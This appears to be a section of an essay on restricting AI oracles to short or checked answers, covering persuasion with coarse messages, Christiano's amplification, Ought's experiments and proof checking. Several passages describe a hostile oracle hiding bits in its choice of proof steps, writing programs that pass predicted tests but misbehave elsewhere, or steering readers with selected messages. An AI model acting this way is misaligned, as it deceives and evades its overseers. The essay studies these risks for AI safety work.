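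### Persuasion with too few messages

Two messages were enough for the prosecutor because the judge had only two possible actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can always replace a complicated set of messages with one recommendation for each action. The number of possible facts, or states, sets a similar limit. In general, optimal persuasion never needs more messages than

min(number of actions, number of states).

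A one-bit message can influence a decision as much as a more detailed one whenever either the decision or the unknown fact is a yes or no. Suppose a scheming clinic owner advises a doctor on whether to order a scan. If she is rational and knows the owner's rule for choosing what to tell her, limiting the owner to a yes or no protects her no more than allowing a percentage.

A shortage of messages matters when there are several actions and several states, and Aybas and Turkel (2019) work out how much in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*. One of their examples has three states with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose these are diseases A, B and C, each with its own drug. A drug company wants doctors to prescribe any of the three drugs, and it controls a diagnostic system that can send only two messages. Doctors know the rule the system uses to choose a message, and they prescribe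 a drug only if they are sure enough of the disease. Among 1,200 patients, 600 have A, 300 have B and 300 have C.

If doctors require 70% certainty, the system can label all 600 patients with A and 200 of those with C as "A", and label everyone else "B". Each label is then correct for 75% of the patients who get it, so every patient gets a drug and a third message would not increase sales.

If doctors require 80%, the company's best option is to group 150 other patients with the 600 who have A. Those 750 get drug A and the remaining 450 get nothing, so only 62.5% receive a drug. With a third message, the company could sell to everyone by telling the truth.

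Limiting the system to two messages made doctors' decisions worse in both cases, since a truthful system with three messages would have let them give every patient the right drug. The limit reduced the company's influence only when doctors required 80% certainty.

Aybas and Turkel explain this as a probability budget. To persuade a doctor, a message must use up enough real cases of one disease, and the company uses its messages on the most common diseases first. Each further message therefore tends to add less influence than the one before, but the last one needed can add a lot because it leaves nobody without a drug. In an example where eight messages achieve full influence, two achieve an eighth of it, five achieve half, and the eighth message adds the final quarter.

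They also prove a limit that applies to any problem of this kind. If V(k) is the most a sender can gain with k messages, measured from the sender's worst possible result, then

V(k + 1) − V(k) ≤ 2 / (k − 1) × V(k).

A third message can at most triple the sender's gain, a fourth can at most double it, and an eleventh can add at most 22%. The proof starts with the best set of k + 1 messages and merges the two that contribute least. Those two account for at most 2/(k + 1) of the total, so the sender loses at most that share. Reducing an output from 101 percentages to 100 therefore gives almost no protection, and only cutting to very few messages can have a large effect.

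Credit ratings suggest that senders exploit coarse categories in practice. Aybas and Turkel cite a 2012 study by Griffin and Tang of 916 complex debt securities that one agency rated between 1997 and 2007. On average, 75.5% of each deal received the top AAA rating, although the agency's own model supported only 63.4%. The agency included weaker debt in its most valuable category, much as the prosecutor's test includes innocent people. Many investors probably didn't know this, so the ratings may have involved deception as well as rational persuasion.

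A sender can get around a shortage of bits by encoding many cases together. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) studies a sender who faces many independent copies of the same problem and has a limited, unreliable channel. By encoding the copies together, the sender can get as close as it likes to an upper bound that depends on the channel's capacity. In the drug example, making doctors 80% sure of a disease for every patient takes only about 0.58 bits per patient, by a rough calculation. A system with one bit per patient sells to 62.5% of patients if it encodes each one separately, but it could sell to nearly all of them if it encoded thousands together. Doctors would have to decode the whole batch before treating anyone, so a hospital could prevent this by requiring a separate answer for each patient.

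### When a short list limits a manipulator

Limiting the number of possible messages works best against a manipulator who needs one particular message out of a great many, such as a door code, a long argument or a design with a hidden flaw. A random message almost never does the same damage, so a short list probably leaves the dangerous one out. The limit does little when the manipulator's aim is already one of the available options, such as a conviction, a missed scan or a launch.

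In those cases the reader's own standards may protect her better, because the limit of p / T does not depend on the number of messages. Suppose a launch would be justified in 1% of alerts, and a general will launch only if she is 95% sure. If she understands how the oracle behaves, it can get her to launch in at most 1.05% of alerts, however long its answers are. The m-fold bound gave no protection on the same question.

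But the general has to know how often the oracle's "yes" is right, and she can't learn that from experience if launches are rare and every mistake is a catastrophe. The m-fold bound doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require a list of answers on which even the worst is tolerable, and nobody can write such a list for the question of whether to launch.

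## What a system limited to short answers cannot do

Restricting an oracle to a list of safe answers also limits its uses. A few bits are enough to choose between treatments doctors already know, but a written treatment plan takes thousands of bits. People can work around this limit by splitting the work into small pieces or by having software check long answers, though both methods have had limited success outside mathematics and similar fields.

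### The cost in questions

Picking one of N options takes log2(N) yes-or-no answers, rounded up. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 drug candidates and wants an oracle to identify the most promising one. She asks whether it is among the first 500, then whether it is in the first half of the remaining candidates, and so on. Ten answers are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024, and a million candidates would take 20.

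Now suppose she wants a new drug. Some drugs are peptides, which are chains of amino acids. If each amino acid can be any of 20 kinds, there are about 10^26 possible chains of 20, so the oracle could spell out a new one in 87 answers. A 500-word explanation of how to make and test the drug would take roughly 3,000 answers. It has about 3,000 letters and spaces, and by a classic estimate English carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of a text from what came before.

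| Task | Yes-or-no answers needed | What the chemist must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among 1,000 drugs | 10 | The 1,000 drugs |
| Design a 20-part peptide | 87 | The format (a chain of 20 amino acids) |
| Write a 500-word explanation | About 3,000 | Only the question |

The figure of 3,000 assumes a perfect code. Spelling out each letter separately would take about 15,000 answers. Even at ten seconds each, 3,000 answers would take over eight hours.

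The 87 answers needed to design the peptide would take only 15 minutes, but they are linked, so the m-fold bound gives almost no protection. To keep the risk of disaster below 1%, the chemist would have to know that a random chain has less than a 1 in 10^28 chance of causing one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's method of checking each answer before asking for the next doesn't help either, because she can test a finished drug in a laboratory but can't test whether its seventh amino acid is right before she knows the rest.

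### Knowing what to ask

These figures assume that people ask ideal questions. Two experiments in which AI models both asked and answered the questions suggest that asking good ones is often the harder part.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt problems in mathematics, science and programming. Haiku then asked a larger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its own approach and revised its answer. On easier tests, Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong but larger models could solve, compared with 7% to 38% on harder tests. Ten one-bit answers seem to have helped a lot for their length, since Opus's full responses averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens (words or parts of words).

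However, Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from making a second attempt. Opus's answers added at most about 9 percentage points on any of the eight tests, and on two Haiku did slightly better without Opus.

Every answer on AIME, a mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could have extracted it from Opus by repeated halving. Haiku recovered only 7% of the problems. It asked about its method instead, for example, whether its approach to a particular step was correct, and a "no" to that reveals very little about the answer.

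When Opus wrote the questions as well, Haiku's recovery rate on a set of Python problems rose from 38% to 52%. But the exchange then carried more than ten bits, because a question such as "Have you allowed for an empty list?" is itself a hint.

The second experiment, in *Re-Search* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on research ideas. Each model received the problem that a machine learning paper had set out to solve and tried to discover the paper's solution by asking up to 100 questions. Another model, which had read the paper, answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". Across 200 papers, most of the six models made nearly all their progress in the first 30 questions. Only the strongest, GPT-5.4, kept improving steadily.

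Weaker models did much better when they could choose from questions that several models had proposed. After 30 rounds, scores were between 5.19 and 5.34 out of 10, whichever of the four models in this test did the choosing. When models started with a survey of possible approaches that included the paper's main idea, they focused on it within a few questions. Gao and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced.

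The same is probably true of people, although neither experiment tested them. Gao and colleagues describe related work that measures a hint as −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability the questioner had assigned to the answer. By this measure, confirming an idea the chemist gave an even chance takes one bit, and confirming one she gave a 1 in 1,000 chance takes about ten. The measure has no finite value for an idea that has never occurred to her, so a yes-or-no oracle can't tell her about it unless her questions happen to lead there.

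### Competition from systems that write and act

A safe oracle offers no protection if people use another kind of AI instead, and Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they probably will. A tool AI provides information and leaves the action to people. For example, it might predict which chemicals would make useful drugs so that doctors can run the trials. An agent AI takes actions itself. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools because they are both more useful and more intelligent.

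The first part of the argument is about speed. If people's share of the time a task takes is h, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole task by a factor of at most

1 / h.

If a human reviewer accounts for half the time needed for a financial trade, a better AI can at most double the speed, while a competitor without a reviewer has no such limit. People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which humans play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and relied on the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. Similarly, the loan specialists who overrode an AI were less accurate than it was.

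The second part is that an agent should learn more efficiently, because it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only answering questions. This assumes that the agent can learn to recognize when acting is unhelpful, and the argument concerns ability rather than safety.

One reply is that much of a modern model's ability comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which requires no action in the world. This is a reasonable defence of tools but a weak one of yes-or-no oracles, because a model trained this way can also write longer answers. Even Google Maps, a standard example of a tool, shows whole routes.

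According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of advanced AI, companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. A chatbot that could answer only yes or no would be useless for writing letters or computer programs. A company might keep a restricted system for its most dangerous questions, but this would achieve little if its staff could ask an ordinary chatbot the same questions.

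The competitive argument is weaker when the job itself is to sort or choose, as in Germany's breast screening programme. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### Limiting what each person reads

A group could divide an AI's output so that each person reads only a small piece, instead of shortening the whole output. This is part of Paul Christiano's plan for amplification, a way of building a capable AI from many small pieces of human reasoning. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit research group that tested the idea, explains it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a hard question but can delegate up to 100 smaller questions to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 more. Researchers would train an AI to imitate such a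 group, use copies of that AI as the assistants in a new group, and repeat the process.

Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, is concerned about messages that would turn a member of the group against the others, such as a clever argument for sabotage. He calls these attacks. Adding more copies of the same person wouldn't help, because the argument would persuade them all. His solution is to divide each question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. He measures the complexity of a question Q as

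k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that someone choosing questions at random, without bad intentions, would come up with Q. Like the m-fold bound, this approach relies on random messages rarely being dangerous.

Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10^8 such questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, but not 10^30 (about 100 bits), and he is unsure about the numbers in between. By his figures, ten people could test about two million random questions a year, so testing 10^8 would take them 50 years. He thinks that if they chose suspicious questions with a little skill, they would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as by testing at random.

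*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) uses the term "low-bandwidth overseer" for someone who can read only a limited set of messages. Saunders estimates that Christiano's two figures correspond to 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. At one bit per letter, they would be closer to 4 and 17 words.

A system limited to short answers loses some abilities. Christiano gives the example of translating from French when no translator sees a whole sentence. The quality would fall, and after enough rounds the group might know only that it should consult a dictionary. He accepts this loss and hopes the group could learn to use outside experts safely. Saunders points out that a table listing the overseer's response to every permitted message could replace the overseer. Any reason to doubt that a vast number of such tables could do a task is therefore also a reason to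 doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

Christiano is more optimistic about recognising pictures. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters disagree about whether an image shows a cat. They support their positions with increasingly simple claims, first about pointed ears and then about lines and angles, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, though three informal rounds are very little evidence.

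Parts that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together, as with the two oracles that each supplied half of a dangerous message. Christiano imagines a group in which one member works out what a user values and another works out which action best serves those values. Neither does anything harmful on its own, but if the first is slightly mistaken about the user's values, the group will pursue the wrong goal very effectively.

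### Ought's experiments

Ought tested whether people could solve problems in small pieces. In its relay experiment, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each programmer saw only the puzzle and the notes and code left by earlier programmers.

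The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so working in relay was probably much less efficient than working alone. But there was no proper comparison, and many puzzles had only a few turns. One participant sometimes needed the full ten minutes to read the notes, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained next step. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code remained until the last of 41 players.

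In 2019 Ought moved on to evaluating answers, which is often easier than producing them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which another judge had to choose between their replies. Neither expert could misquote the review.

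Ought could not show that this worked reliably. It had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but most of the strategies that emerged were too specific to the game. One attempt ran for more than two months, with 42 smaller questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached a decision.

The last experiment used simpler arguments. Ought (2020) had experts write true and false claims about film reviews and support them with quotations, while other experts chose quotations to rebut the claims. In the most detailed version, the argument had several steps and each judge saw only one. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

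| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

With the longer arguments, the judges accepted only one false claim but rejected more than half of the true ones. Even this result is optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' opinions after seeing the data. Other rules gave accuracies as low as 55%, and judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

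Some errors came directly from seeing only short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning to insult them as immature adults. This was clear from the full review but not from any short quotation.

A judge who reads 650 characters receives roughly 650 bits, far more than the 27 to 100 bits Christiano had in mind. Ought was testing an easier version of the problem, so Saunders argues that if people can't manage that version, they won't manage the low-bandwidth one either. The failures aren't conclusive, since the participants had little practice and the methods were new. However, Ought (2020) reports that it finished this line of experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters.

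### Long answers that only software reads

A more promising way around this limitation is to let the AI write at any length, have ordinary software check the result, and show people only whether it passed. This suits mathematics well, because checking a proof usually takes much less computation than finding one.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposes building mathematical oracles, which answer only mathematical questions. It describes computer algebra programs as a primitive version. These programs are powerful but sometimes wrong. For example, one gives x^(n+1)/(n+1) as the integral of x^n, which fails when n is −1, where the answer is ln x. Theorem provers are stricter because they accept only steps that follow from stated axioms, but they are laborious to use and poor at simplifying expressions.

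Sarma and Hay want to combine theorem provers with algebra software. In one of their examples, the theorem prover Isabelle sets up a proof that n^5 ≤ 5^n for whole numbers from 5 upwards, and the algebra program Maple expands (x + 1)^5 for it. Neither could complete the proof alone. If Isabelle accepts the expansion without checking it, the proof is only as reliable as Maple. In the safest design, the prover verifies every simplification, but rebuilding the algebra software this way would be an enormous job.

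AI systems can now write long proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. Suppose mathematicians state a theorem in Lean, an oracle writes a proof of any length, and the checker reports "accepted" or "not accepted" and then deletes the proof. The mathematicians receive one bit, but "accepted" is more trustworthy than an ordinary oracle's "yes" because even a hostile oracle can't get a false theorem accepted unless the checker has a fault. The oracle can still withhold a proof it has found, so "not accepted" doesn't mean the theorem is false.

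When a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, but it may not mean what people think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. An engineer might ask for a proof that a spacecraft never runs out of fuel, stated as "fuel − fuel used ≥ 0". If she uses natural numbers, this statement is always true, so the checker would accept a proof of it even if the flight needed twice as much fuel as the tank holds.

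A proof can be unsafe to read even after it has been accepted as valid. Mathematicians usually want to read a proof to learn why the theorem is true, but a long proof leaves the oracle many free choices. If two equally valid steps are available at each of 200 points, the oracle can encode 200 bits in its choices, in addition to anything it writes in the comments. Deleting the proof removes this risk, but also removes any new ideas the proof contained.

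### Which answers software can check

People can use a theorem without seeing its proof, but to use a computer program or a drug, they have to run the program or take the drug. The insecure database in Gwern's example, mentioned earlier, would cause a leak even if nobody read the plan that specified it. For such products, the check must cover everything that could do harm.

| Task | What software can check | What remains uncertain |
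|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Prove a theorem | That every step is valid | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Write a program | Properties that someone has stated formally, or results on chosen tests | Everything the statement or tests leave out |
| Design a drug | Whether the molecule follows known chemical rules | Whether it is safe and effective |
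| Recommend a policy | Whether the costs add up | Whether the policy is wise |

Factoring is the ideal case because a number has only one set of prime factors. Once people have chosen the number and the order in which the factors appear, the oracle can give only one correct answer, however long that answer is. Sudoku puzzles with a single solution have the same advantage.

Programs are harder to check. Sarma and Hay note that proving a program correct is often more demanding than writing it, so industry has mostly reserved such proofs for critical systems and relied on tests elsewhere. Tests catch many accidental mistakes, but an oracle that can predict the tests could write a program that passes them and misbehaves only in other situations.

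Software can quickly confirm that the chemist's peptide has 20 amino acids, but finding out whether it treats the disease requires laboratory tests and clinical trials. That means making the oracle's molecule and eventually giving it to people.
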